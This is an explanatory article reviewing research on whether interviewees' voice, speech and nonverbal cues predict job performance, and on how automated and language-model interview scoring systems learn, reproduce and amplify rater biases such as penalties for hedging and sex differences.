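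The estimates are imprecise. Averaging the two vocal results gives a correlation of .19, with a 95% interval from about .04 to .34. DeGroot and Motowidlo report the .18 as statistically significant, which is puzzling because with 60 people a correlation normally has to reach about .25 for significance, or .21 in a test that considers only positive relationships.

A composite also cannot show which cue mattered. The relationship could come mostly from speaking rate or from pitch, so an employer could not use this result to justify preferring deep voices or fast talkers. The visual composite includes physical attractiveness, which is not a behaviour.

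These people were already managers, so the study does not follow applicants into a new job. Managers who are doing well may sound more confident because of their success. But the correlation may be smaller than it would be among all applicants, because companies had already selected these managers. Related studies have the same limitation. *Aural and Visual Sources of Validity in Structured Employment Interviews* (Motowidlo and Burnett, 1995) used recorded simulated interviews with 40 utility managers, and *Evidence of predictive and incremental validity of personality factors, vocal attractiveness* (DeGroot and Kluemper, 2007) studied 154 customer service employees.

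*What You See May Not Be What You Get*, a meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, covers a wider range of behaviour: appearance, impression management (deliberate attempts to make a good impression, such as praising oneself), and verbal and nonverbal behaviour. It examines how closely each relates to interview ratings and to later job performance. As the title suggests, a candidate who impresses an interviewer will not necessarily do well at work. Its average correlation of .40 for positive nonverbal behaviour is with interview ratings, not job performance. The job performance measures are also ratings, so they raise the same doubt as the ratings of DeGroot and Motowidlo's managers.

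### Useful skill or shared bias?

DeGroot and Motowidlo found that liking, trust and perceived credibility helped explain why vocal cues were related to job performance. The same reactions helped explain why interviewers judged people with certain vocal and visual cues more favourably.

One interpretation is that a pleasant voice helps people do their jobs. A manager who sounds trustworthy may get more cooperation from staff, a salesperson may persuade more customers, and a nurse with a calm voice may reassure patients. In such jobs, a candidate's voice would be relevant to the hiring decision.

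The other interpretation is that supervisors and interviewers like the same people. Frauendorfer (2013), in *Social Perception in Personnel Selection*, argues that supervisors' ratings resemble recruiters' ratings because likability probably influences both. A supervisor may give the more likable of two employees a higher score for identical work.

This bias would not have to be large to produce DeGroot and Motowidlo's results. Suppose that vocal cues correlate at .60 with how much a supervisor likes an employee, and that liking correlates at .32 with the supervisor's rating, accounting for about 10% of the variation in ratings. Vocal cues would then correlate with the rating at .19 (.60 × .32), even if they were unrelated to the quality of the work.

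*Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions* takes the more favourable view, recommending that interviewers treat the cues as information instead of ignoring them as bias. Raters formed impressions of candidates' personalities from only one channel, and these impressions partly explained the relationship between nonverbal cues and performance measures. But the statistics could look the same if supervisors form the same impressions as interviewers and reward employees for them.

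Frauendorfer cites research on sales representatives by Barrick, Mount and Strauss (1993), in which general mental ability was related to supervisors' ratings but not to sales volume. One possible reason is that intelligent people are better at appearing competent to their supervisors.

*Examining the impact of vocal attractiveness on team performance* studied 378 business students who worked in 107 teams on a semester-long simulation of a human resources department. Team members evaluated one another, and a computer scored the teams' decisions. Teams with more attractive voices received better performance ratings, even after allowing for mood and mental ability, and members' personal reactions to one another explained this. Because this result concerns ratings, it does not show that those teams made better decisions.

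### Counting results on the job

Frauendorfer counted what people achieved instead of using supervisors' ratings. The study used the Swiss interviews for a research assistant job. Eight of the 62 applicants dropped out after the interview, and Frauendorfer hired the other 54 regardless of how well they had done, so the results include people whom an employer would normally have rejected. Sources conflict on the number of men and women in the recordings, but 39 of the 54 people hired were women, so Nguyen's count of 45 women and 17 men must be correct.

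The new employees spent half of their four hours in a public square and half in university buildings, asking passers-by to sign up for an unpaid, one-hour study. Everyone worked in the same places at the same times of day and expected to earn more if they recruited more people. They averaged 9.3 sign-ups an hour, with a standard deviation of 4.6.

Software measured how long applicants spoke in the interview, how often they paused briefly, and how often they nodded or made short responses such as "mhm" while listening. Human observers scored smiling and gaze. The table shows how these behaviours and two self-ratings correlated with the recruiters' hireability ratings and with sign-ups per hour. With 54 people, a correlation must reach about .27 in either direction to be statistically significant.

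| Measure | Recruiters' rating | Sign-ups per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | .47 | −.26 |
| Looking at the interviewer | .36 | .09 |
| Nodding while listening | .22 | .21 |
| Fluency (fewer short pauses) | .17 | .20 |
| Short responses while listening | .09 | −.16 |
| Smiling | −.01 | .15 |
| Self-rated extraversion | .36 | −.04 |
| Self-rated persuasion skills | .31 | .10 |

The recruiters' ratings correlated at −.02 with sign-ups. The 95% interval runs from about −.29 to .25, so the recruiters may have had some ability to pick good workers for this job, but probably not much. The personality and mental ability scores they had seen did not predict sign-ups either.

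Luck doesn't convincingly explain this failure. If passers-by decided independently, chance would account for only about a tenth of the variation in sign-ups. Friends may have signed up together, which would make the true figure higher, but employees differed enough that good predictors should have shown some relationship with sign-ups.

Speaking time is the clearest example of a cue that misled the recruiters. They preferred applicants who talked more (.47), but these applicants tended to collect fewer sign-ups (−.26). The difference between the two figures is too large to attribute to chance, although the negative relationship with sign-ups is itself uncertain. Frauendorfer suggests that people who are good at signing up passers-by listen well and know when to let someone leave, or that people who are at ease with strangers give more concise answers. Frauendorfer proposed these explanations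 after seeing the result and acknowledges that one might have expected the opposite.

Frauendorfer concludes that vocal behaviour predicts job performance and visual behaviour does not, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. Speaking time, fluency and short responses together accounted for 14% of the variation in sign-ups. The thesis describes this result as significant, but its p-value of .052 narrowly misses the usual threshold of .05. The three visual cues accounted for 6%, which is about what would be expected by chance from three measures unrelated to sign-ups in a group of 54. However, the study had only about a three in ten chance of detecting a true correlation of .20, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit of smiling or nodding.

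The vocal measures did reach statistical significance in another analysis, in which Frauendorfer added them to a model that already contained the questionnaires, the mental ability test and the recruiters' ratings. They accounted for a further 16% of the variation (p = .042). Of the three measures, only speaking time was individually significant.

The job lasted four hours and required employees to approach strangers, so the results may not apply to jobs that involve long relationships with clients or little contact with anyone. Frauendorfer measured performance by the number of people who signed up, not the number who later took part in a study. An employee who pressured people into leaving their names could therefore score well without providing many participants. Frauendorfer also mentions an unpublished study in which recruiters correctly inferred applicants' later performance from 40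 seconds of an interview, so recruiters may not always do as badly as they did here.

If an employer uses such results to select new applicants and starts rewarding short answers, applicants will learn to give them, and the length of an answer will then reveal less about the person. Frauendorfer argues that faking is not a serious concern, because it would hide real relationships between behaviour and performance, not create false ones. That may be true of a study in which applicants do not know which behaviour counts.

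### Which outcomes could settle the question?

Counts of sales or sign-ups don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but they still depend on how other people react to the employee. Passers-by saw and heard the employees in Frauendorfer's study, and may have responded to an attractive voice just as an interviewer would. If customers buy more from people with certain voices, the voice does predict sales, but part of that relationship may reflect customers' prejudices and not the employee's skill or effort. Customer satisfaction scores have the same weakness.

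A stricter test would have someone assess the work without seeing or hearing the employee, for example by counting the errors in a set of records or grading an anonymous written report. For jobs in which the voice is part of the work, researchers could check whether a call solved the customer's problem, and assign calls at random so that no employee tends to get easier customers.

The most informative study would collect both a supervisor's rating and an independent measure of performance for the same employees, in jobs with and without much personal contact. If vocal cues predicted supervisors' ratings of data-entry clerks but not the clerks' speed or errors, that would suggest that voice influences supervisors without reflecting the quality of the work. If the same cues predicted how many problems call centre employees solve, voice would probably be useful in that job. To have an 80% chance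 of detecting a correlation of .20, researchers would need about 194 people in each job, more than three times as many as Frauendorfer had.

### Automated scores and job performance

Hickman and colleagues note in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2022) that companies selling automated video interviews often claim that the scores predict job performance. Published evidence for this is scarce. When Liff, Mondragon and colleagues wrote *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, they knew of no earlier research comparing such scores with employers' own measures of performance.

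Liff and colleagues built models to score 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. Trained raters watched applicants' recorded answers and scored them against descriptions of good and poor responses. The models learned to reproduce these scores from transcripts. On average, the models' scores correlated with the raters' at .66. The researchers excluded tone of voice and facial expression, partly because such measures can increase differences between demographic groups.

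The models were tested in five US organizations. In four of them, people completed the interview before being hired. In the fifth, the insurance call centre that measured customer satisfaction, existing employees completed it.

| Job | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales by telephone | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | .27 |
| Insurance customer service | Customer satisfaction | 259 | .26 |
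| Retail call centre | Quality score from supervisors, customers and checks on standards | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance customer service | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |
| Factory maintenance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |

The average correlation between interview scores and job performance was .24. Among 100 employees, about 29 of the 50 with the higher interview scores would also be in the top half for performance. Liff and colleagues compare this with an average of .32 for structured interviews scored by people (Sackett and colleagues, 2022), which corresponds to about 30 of the 50. Both correlations come mostly from people who got the job, and neither is corrected for this, so the correlations among all applicants may be higher.

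The scores predicted revenue and customer satisfaction at least as well as they predicted supervisors' ratings, so a bias shared by raters and supervisors cannot explain the whole relationship between scores and performance. This is encouraging evidence that a model trained on human ratings can measure something relevant to the job, at least when the raters have clear standards and the model uses only words. Four of the five researchers work for HireVue, which sells these assessments, so an independent study would be valuable.

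The results do not support scoring applicants' faces or voices. Liff and colleagues did not test whether adding nonverbal cues would improve predictions of performance, and they argue that employers should not use such cues until substantial evidence shows that the cues help without widening group differences. They also had no human scores for the people in the five organizations, so they could not test whether the models predicted performance better than human interviewers would have.

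Developers could also replace interview ratings with better training labels. *Better job application systems* (2025) proposes using validated measures as labels, together with behaviour that is hard to fake. Its prototype estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews. Mental ability is related to performance in many jobs, but it is not a measure of performance. In Frauendorfer's study it correlated at only .03 with sign-ups, so even a system that measured it perfectly would have helped little in choosing people for that job.

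## What does a model trained on interview ratings learn?

A model trained on interview ratings learns which measurable features went with high ratings in its training recordings. In a well-documented early example, these included fast speech, few filler words and smiling, as well as an acoustic measurement with no evident connection to any job. Newer systems can interpret what candidates say instead of only counting words, but most still learn from human ratings. Graders that don't need this training also favour certain wording. In one test, seven language models gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "I think" than to more direct answers with the same content.

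### From 138 mock interviews to a formula

In *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance*, Iftekhar Naim and colleagues combined words, voice and facial expression in one model. They used 138 mock interviews with 69 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all native English speakers. Each student had two interviews with a career counsellor. The interviews averaged just under five minutes, and the counsellors always asked the same five questions. The counsellors did not describe a job, so the ratings could not reflect how well a student suited one.

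The training labels came from nine crowd workers, whom the researchers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The counsellors had also rated the students, but they had given them feedback after each interview, which could have influenced their ratings. The workers answered 16 questions about each video on a scale from 1 to 7, including how likely the student was to be hired. The researchers then calculated a weighted average:

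label = (λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₉s₉) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₉)

Here s is a worker's score and λ is that worker's reliability, which is high if the worker's scores are usually close to the labels. Because the labels and the reliabilities depend on each other, software recalculates each in turn until both stop changing. The published formula for λ is inverted, presumably by a misprint, and would give the most weight to the least consistent worker.

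This method measures reliability by agreement among workers. If one worker noticed that a charming student had not answered the question and the other eight missed it, the label would mostly reflect their opinion.

Naim and colleagues turned each interview into about 90 numerical features. Some described the voice, such as its pitch, loudness and pauses. Others counted types of words, such as pronouns or words for positive emotions, or measured smiles, nods and the position of the eyebrows and lips. The transcribers were told to include every "uh" and "umm". The researchers rescaled each feature so that 0 meant average and 1 meant one standard deviation above average.

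The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature (x) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Training adjusts an algorithm's weights to bring its predictions close to the labels. Nothing in this process indicates whether a feature matters for a job.

### How closely the model matched the raters

On videos left out of training, the model's predictions correlated at about .70 with the workers' hiring recommendations. If we split 100 candidates at the median as before, about 37 of the 50 with the highest predictions would also be in the upper half of the workers' ratings.

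Naim and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to an interview picked at random from the upper half of the human ratings than to one picked at random from the lower half. Guessing would produce an AUC of .50.

| Rating | AUC |
|---|---|
| Excited | .904 |
| Recommended for hiring | .815 |
| Made proper eye contact | .676 |
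| Spoke at a good rate | .608 |
| Not stressed | .604 |

The model predicted stress poorly, and the workers who rated it agreed little. Disagreement limits any model's accuracy because no model can predict the random part of a rating. A model's correlation with the ratings can be no higher than the square root of their reliability. If the averaged stress ratings had a reliability of .36, for example, even a model that perfectly captured the workers' shared opinion would reach only .60. Other research also suggests that observers have difficulty seeing stress, so a commercial "stress score" trained on such ratings would deserve little trust.

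The weak result on eye contact is more likely due to missing information, since the researchers couldn't track the students' eyes. The result for speaking rate is more surprising, because the software counted words per second directly. The workers agreed little about this rating too. A linear model also can't represent that people can speak too slowly or too quickly, since each extra word per second changes the score by the same amount.

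### The same answer with a different delivery

The table compares two candidates who give the same answers, using the weights for the hiring recommendation. The second candidate speaks more slowly, smiles less and has longer average pauses, each by one standard deviation, and uses two standard deviations more fillers.

| Feature | Weight | Difference in standard deviations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
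| Words per second | .138 | −1 | −.138 |
| Filler words | −.126 | +2 | −.252 |
| Smiling | .101 | −1 | −.101 |
| Average pause | −.088 | +1 | −.088 |
| Total | | | −.579 |

The researchers rescaled the features but apparently not the ratings, so the second candidate would lose a little over half a point on the seven-point scale. They do not report how much the ratings varied. If the standard deviation was one point, that loss would drop a candidate from the middle of the group to about the 28th percentile.

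The real loss could be larger, because the calculation holds all other features constant. Someone who speaks slowly and pauses for longer usually also says fewer different words per second (weight .088), is silent for more of the interview (−.094) and has a longer maximum pause (−.069). If each of these also worsened by one standard deviation, the total loss would rise to .830.

This overlap also makes individual weights hard to interpret. Words per second, different words per second and the total number of words measure nearly the same thing, so the algorithm can shift weight from one to another with little effect on the predictions. The weight of .138 for speaking rate applies only within this formula. It doesn't measure how much raters care about speed or show that speaking faster would improve anyone's rating.

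### Problems with the MIT results

Naim and colleagues tested the model 1,000 times, each time training it on a random 80% of the videos and testing it on the rest. They split the data by video rather than by student, and every student appears in two videos. About four in five test videos would therefore show a student whose other interview was in the training set, since 110 of the other 137 videos were used for training.

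This can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the two ratings for each student correlate at .60. A model that recognised the student and repeated the rating from their other interview would reach about .60 on most of the test videos, without learning anything useful about new candidates. A linear model is too simple to recognise people perfectly, but with about 90 features and only 110 training videos it can adapt to individual voices and faces. The researchers could have avoided the problem by keeping both of a student's interviews on the same side of the split. Because they didn't, we can't tell how far below .70 the correlation would fall for new students.

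Some of the written conclusions also don't match the published weights. The paper reports that using more positive words goes with better hiring ratings, but the weight for positive words is negative (−.077). A feature can correlate positively with ratings and still have a negative weight once the model accounts for other features. But a student who followed the advice to use more positive words would get a lower score from this model.

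The paper also advises candidates to say "we" instead of "I". Neither word has one of the 20 largest weights for hiring, and "I" appears only in the list for friendliness.

The bandwidth of the first formant has the second-largest weight for hiring (−.134). Formants are the frequencies at which a speaker's throat and mouth resonate, and bandwidth is how broad a resonance is. A first formant one standard deviation broader would lower a candidate's predicted rating more than smiling one standard deviation less. Bandwidth may reflect something raters noticed, such as how clear a voice was, or it may have correlated with low ratings by chance among these 69 students. It has no evident connection to the ability to do a job, so it may well be a shortcut. Maximum pitch has a positive weight (.070), although pitch is related to a speaker's sex.

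The study still has value despite these problems. Naim and colleagues published their weights, so readers can find such problems, and they acknowledge that the ratings may not match real hiring decisions. The negative weights for fillers and pauses also agree with the research on human judges. But the study supports only the conclusion that a formula can reproduce much of what crowd workers think of MIT students in a mock interview, which is narrower than its advice suggests.

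### What the Swiss interviews add

*Hire me* (Nguyen, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2014) used the 62 Swiss interviews. According to Naim and colleagues, the paper's model predicted the hiring rating from nonverbal cues alone.

For the Swiss recordings, unlike the MIT ones, the recruiters' ratings can be compared with how many people the applicants later signed up. The two were almost unrelated, so a model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would have been just as poor at predicting sign-ups, even though its developers could truthfully have advertised perfect agreement with professional recruiters.

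Another possible shortcut is the interviewer's nodding, which Nguyen found was more frequent with highly rated applicants. A model with access to both sides of the conversation could use those nods to predict the rating, even though they aren't the applicant's behaviour. This can't happen in an automated video interview, which has no live interviewer.

### Current audio and video models

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers now commonly use AI to assess interview answers. Researchers have built larger datasets and mostly replaced hand-picked features with neural networks, which learn their own features from raw video, sound and text. These networks can detect patterns that nobody thought to measure, but they have no short list of weights that an outsider could check.

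Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *RecruitView*, collected 2,011 clips, averaging 30 seconds, from more than 300 people at Indian universities. Clinical psychologists watched pairs of clips in which two people answered the same question, and chose who did better on each of 12 qualities. Software converted about 27,000 of these choices into scores. The difference between two clips' scores gives the predicted probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one, which is about 73% for a one-point difference.

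The researchers divided the data by person, which avoids the main problem with the MIT test. Their best model reached an average rank correlation of .568 with the psychologists' scores. A rank correlation compares the order of the candidates instead of their exact scores. This is lower than the MIT model's .70, but the newer model isn't necessarily worse, because the clips are much shorter, the average covers personality as well as interview performance, and the model was tested on people who weren't in its training data.

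Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, trained another system on the same clips and reached .541. They also trained its scoring component on interviews with some of the 101 employees they studied from three hotels in southern China, then tested the system on the others, where it reached .639. This test group had only about ten people, so the 95% interval is wide, from .43 to .71.

The table shows what each channel contributed, measured by how well Gupta's model did with that channel alone and how well Wang's did without it.

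| Channel | Only this channel (Gupta and colleagues) | All but this channel (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Video | .452 | .490 |
| Words | .425 | .439 |
| Sound | .379 | .458 |
| Complete model | .568 | .541 |

Video was the most useful single channel, but removing the transcript lowered performance the most. One explanation is that video and sound partly duplicate each other, while the transcript contains information that the other channels lack. The two systems also differ in many other ways. Neither result shows which visible behaviour mattered. The averages also include a score for facial expression, which naturally favours video.

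### What the newer labels contain

Some of these models' preferences come directly from the label definitions. Gupta and colleagues define "speaking skills" partly as avoiding filler words, so a model that predicts this label well will tend to give lower scores to people who say "um" a lot. The researchers asked the psychologists to judge the use of filler words, so this preference is not an accidental shortcut.

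The scores for content are more worrying. The "answer score" is supposed to reflect whether an answer is relevant, coherent and well structured, but it correlates at .74 with the facial expression score. The general interview score is more closely related to facial expression (.80) than to the answer score (.74). Correlations this high suggest a halo effect like the one in studies of human interviewers, although people with expressive faces may also give better answers.

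Converting the choices to scores may have strengthened these correlations. Gupta and colleagues used a method that assumes a few common factors explain most of the 12 qualities, which pulls the scores for different qualities closer together. The psychologists may therefore have distinguished content from expression more clearly than the final labels show. But a model learns from the final labels, so it can partly predict the quality of an answer from the candidate's face.

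Better labels would help more than a more powerful network here. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which introduces another dataset of recorded interviews, also argues that scores need reliable human ratings and structured interviews to reflect more than superficial behaviour. Another problem is that too few people have been rated. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) warns that modern networks describe each recording with far more numbers than there are people with ratings, so they can easily learn coincidental patterns.

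### Explanations that cover only part of the score

Wang and colleagues designed their system to show the evidence for its scores. It first writes short notes, each making a timestamped claim about something such as a pause, and then uses them for scoring. Two people checked 870 of these notes against the recordings, which fully supported 81% of them. Notes on words were more accurate (90%) than notes on video (77%) or sound (75%).

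The system bases its score on both the notes and long lists of numbers that summarise the recording but that people cannot interpret. Removing the notes lowered the rank correlation from .541 to .435, while removing the numbers instead lowered it to .261. An employer who reads accurate notes about a candidate would therefore still not know everything that affected the score.

Wang and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to rate the recordings without training them on the human scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached a rank correlation of .328 on the hotel interviews but −.420 on the student clips, where it tended to give higher ratings to the people whom the psychologists rated lower. Three other models also had negative correlations on the student clips, although one was close to zero, so the cause may be the instructions or the labels. These models are older than the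 best ones available in late 2026, but the result shows why developers need to compare a grader's scores with human scores before using it.

### Language models that read the transcript

A developer can give a language model written instructions and have it score an interview transcript, without training it on rated interviews. How the model scores the transcript then depends on its general training and the instructions.

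In *Leveraging Large Language Models*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) used six language models to score written answers and transcribed interview answers from aspiring school principals. More capable models and more detailed instructions led to more consistent scores, which agreed closely with those of trained human scorers.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports 4,600 ratings of interview answers by nine recent models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models sometimes gave the same answer a different score when they rated it again. They also used so little of the five-point scale that it effectively had only 2.03 categories.

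That figure comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly scores spread across a scale. The models' scores had 44% of the maximum entropy for five categories, and 5 to the power of .44 is 2.03. A model that gave half of all answers a 3 and the other half a 4 would have almost the same figure. On such a scale, a small penalty for a candidate's style will usually leave the score unchanged, but it can lower the score by a whole point if the answer is near the boundary.

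### Hedging when the content stays the same

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that is the clearest test of style. The researchers wrote two versions of the answers to 100 interview questions for software engineers and checked the pairs by hand. One version contained hedges, such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of", which make a statement less definite. The other gave the same information directly.

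Seven language models rated the answers on a five-point scale in simulated interviews with ten questions each. All seven preferred the direct answers, which averaged 3.276, to the hedged ones, which averaged 2.610. The hedged scores were 20% lower. The abstract reports them as 25.6% lower, but that figure is close to how much higher the direct scores were.

A difference of two thirds of a point can decide whether a candidate advances. The benchmark's software used a threshold of 3.0, and the two averages fall on either side of it.

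The models' written comments suggest that hedging also affected judgements of candidates' knowledge. The researchers examined 11 direct and 11 hedged interviews for Llama 70B, the model with the largest bias. Its comments described the candidate as having at least a basic understanding of the subject in seven of the direct interviews but only two of the hedged ones.

The test has limitations. A hedge in a technical answer can show that the candidate is unsure of the facts, and an employer might reasonably prefer a candidate who knows how a database works to one who is unsure. Kharchenko and colleagues tried to avoid hedges that implied ignorance, but a reader can't always tell whether a hedge reflects ignorance or just a way of speaking. The benchmark also compares heavy hedging with none, whereas real interviewees typically use about 20 hedges per 1,000 words. The models tested were smaller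 than the best ones at the time, and newer models may behave differently.

### Hedging in real transcripts

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 to score 194 transcripts of practice interviews with job seekers in India, the UK and Ireland, then examined which features of the language predicted the scores. Candidates who hedged more did not get significantly lower scores for hireability, and the estimate was slightly positive (0.127, t = 1.24).

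The two studies are compatible. Real candidates also differ in what they say, and those who hedge more may give more thoughtful answers, which could hide a penalty for hedging. The differences in hedging between real candidates are also much smaller than in the benchmark. The benchmark is the better evidence that hedging can lower a score, but the transcripts suggest that it doesn't dominate scores in practice.

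Longer sentences and easier language both predicted lower scores in Rao's study, but these results are difficult to interpret because the two measures are strongly correlated (−.93). Speech also has no punctuation, so the transcription software inserted the sentence breaks, and a candidate's measured sentence length depends partly on where it put them.

A more recent experiment suggests that rewording an answer rarely changes a model's recommendation. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested interview answers in three equivalent versions: standard, conversational and concise. A rule withheld a recommendation when the versions led to different decisions. In the final test, it withheld only 11 of about 195 recommendations. But an AI model had written the answers, and the versions did not test heavy hedging. A change in wording could also lower a score without changing the recommendation.

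Outside interviews, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that simple vocabulary and short sentences had little effect on the scores a language model gave to written answers. Spelling mistakes affected scores only when more than 30% of characters were wrong, while answers that didn't address the question usually scored very low. A language model can therefore grade mainly on content, at least for some tasks.

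### Do language models mark down "um"?

None of these studies tested a language model on the same interview answer with and without filler words, so the effect of fillers on the score remains unknown. Hedges such as "I think" differ from fillers such as "um" because they slightly change the meaning of a sentence.

Some systems may penalize disfluency. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, identified examples of disfluency when it assessed transcripts of spoken interviews. But an "um" can affect an assessment based on a transcript only if the transcript includes it. The MIT transcribers had to write down every filler, while automatic transcription software often leaves fillers out. Two employers using the same language model could therefore treat hesitant candidates differently because they chose different transcription software.

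Ordinary transcripts leave out silent pauses. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes an experiment on language tests in which researchers added information about pauses to the text, either as totals and averages or by marking where each pause occurred. The choice made no difference to the model's fluency scores. This suggests that a text model may make little use of the details of pauses even when it has them, though the speakers were language learners, not job candidates.

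Models that take audio as input can detect both fillers and pauses. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tests how well such models handle disfluent speech by inserting fillers, repetitions and silences into spoken sentences. Researchers could apply the same method to the grading of interview answers, which the paper does not test. They could have a speech model score each answer in its original form, with six added fillers, and with silences of the same length in place of those fillers. Scoring each version several times would show whether any difference between versions was larger than the variation between repeated scores of the same version.

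## How do sex, race and recording conditions get into the score?

A model trained on interview ratings can score men and women differently even if sex is not one of its inputs. This can happen because the raters who supplied the training labels were biased, because features such as vocal pitch reveal a candidate's sex, because a poor camera or microphone changes the score, or because the model works less well for people unlike those in its training data. In the clearest example, human hireability ratings differed slightly between women and men, and the difference in the model's scores was more than three times as large. The evidence on race is much weaker, partly because datasets contain few candidates from minority groups.

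### Biased labels

Suppose raters give women half a point less than men for equally good answers. A model trained on those ratings will also score women lower if its features distinguish women from men. Comparing its scores with the raters' won't reveal the bias, because a model that copies the bias matches the raters' scores better than one that doesn't.

Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, cite research in which interviewers were less likely to hire people who were older, unattractive, of a different race from the interviewer, or of a sex that people don't associate with the job, such as men applying to be nurses. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, people who thought that an accent reveals a speaker's other qualities based their judgements of employability more on how hard the speaker was to follow.

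Leong and colleagues tested whether such biases can be detected in ratings. They used recordings of 260 people, each answering eight questions for an entry-level office job. Five raters had scored every answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers split the answers at the median into above average and below average. Two other people then labelled each candidate's sex, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and any facial stigma, as well as how much of the room was visible and how bare the wall was. The researchers used several models to predict the rating from these nine labels, without any information about what the candidate said or did.

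| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using only the nine labels | .742 | .756 | .748 |
| Model of candidates' behaviour | .606 | .915 | .727 |
| Always guessing "above average" | .510 | 1.00 | .675 |
| Simple additive model using only the nine labels | .581 | .567 | .572 |

Precision is the share of answers the model labelled above average that were above average. Recall is the share of above-average answers that the model identified. F1 combines the two (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)) and favours models that often predict "above average", which is why a constant guess of "above average" does so well. Accuracy was about 74% for the best labels-only model, 65% for the behaviour model and 51% for the constant guess.

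Labels such as a candidate's sex, race and wall may have predicted the rating better than behaviour did because together they identified the candidate. Leong and colleagues point out that their test used new answers from people who were already in the training data. The nine labels can be combined in 81,000 ways, and the study had only 254 usable candidates, so a combination could often identify one person. The model could then predict the rating of one answer from the same person's other answers, even if the ratings were unbiased.

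This could explain the whole result. About 40% of the candidates had all their answers in the same half of the ratings. A model that recognised everyone would get all of those answers right, and would need to be right on only 57% of the rest to reach 74% overall.

The additive model's poor result also points to this explanation. If raters simply preferred attractive people or typical American accents, an additive model should have detected that, but it was right only about 57% of the time. The more successful models could use combinations of labels, which recognising a person requires. However, some biases also depend on combinations, for instance if age counts against women but not men, so the additive result isn't conclusive.

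Comparing ratings between groups is a more direct way to look for bias. In *AVI-Personality*, five professional recruiters rated mock interviews for a management traineeship. Among the 646 candidates, gender accounted for 2.4% of the variation in rated interview performance that other characteristics did not explain, education for 4.3% and ethnicity for 0.5%. These differences are small and may partly reflect better answers from some groups. However, the researchers merged the smallest ethnic groups, which could hide a difference affecting one of them. All the candidates were native English speakers, so the data cannot show how the recruiters would have rated someone with a foreign accent.

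### Proxies for sex

Developers often leave sex and race out of a model's inputs, which is called fairness through unawareness. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, show why this may not be enough. They asked 511 college students to record answers to six questions for a hypothetical job. At least three trained raters scored each student's hireability, intelligence and personality. They then trained a model to reproduce the scores from about 7,900 features. Roughly 7,500 of these described the students' words, 250 their faces and movements, and 125 their voices.

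Sex was not one of the features, but the voice measurements included pitch and shimmer (small variations in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next), and both are correlated with a speaker's sex. What a speaker says can also indicate their sex, for example when a student describes captaining a women's football team.

The table gives the difference between men's and women's average scores as an effect size (d). A negative number means that women scored higher.

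| Quality | Human ratings | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | −.11 | −.37 |
| Perceived intelligence | −.06 | −.29 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | −.49 |
| Openness | −.13 | −.39 |
| Conscientiousness | −.34 | −.61 |
| Agreeableness | −.13 | −.22 |
| Emotional stability | .36 | .66 |

The gap between women and men was wider in the model's scores than in the ratings for all seven qualities. It favoured women on six of them and men on emotional stability. The result for agreeableness means little, because the model could hardly predict that quality.

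The gap in human ratings of hireability was small enough that it could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from about −.29 to .07. The interval for the model's gap, from about −.55 to −.19, excludes zero. *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) reports that another algorithm, which assesses personality from recorded interviews, also often amplified gender differences in favour of women.

### Why a small gap grows

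Booth and colleagues note that the model's predictions ranged only from about 3 to 6, while the raters used the whole scale from 1 to 7. The narrower range could help explain the larger gaps, because d is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of the scores.

When a model's features don't show how good a candidate is, it will usually predict a score near the average. If the features reveal the candidate's sex, the model will tend to predict scores closer to the women's average for women and closer to the men's average for men. The gap between the two averages stays the same, but individual scores vary less around each average, so the groups overlap less.

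Suppose women average 5.11 in the human ratings and men 5.00, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, so the gap is .11 standard deviations. The model's hireability scores had a rank correlation of .43 with the raters' scores, and the predictions of a well-fitted model with that accuracy have a standard deviation of only about .43. If the predictions keep the full 0.11-point difference, the gap becomes .11 / .43, or .26 standard deviations. The narrower spread of the predictions could therefore account for more than half of the increase from .11 to .37. The rest could be chance, or the model may have rewarded features that are more common among women for other reasons.

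When an employer ranks candidates by the model's scores and invites the top 10% for a second interview, the narrower range of scores means that a small difference between the groups moves more people across the cut-off.

### Working out the adverse impact ratio

To see how this would affect selection, Booth and colleagues chose the top 10% of students, first by the human ratings and then by the model's predictions. They compared the sexes using the adverse impact ratio, the selection rate of the less often selected group divided by the other group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below .80 is initial evidence of discrimination.

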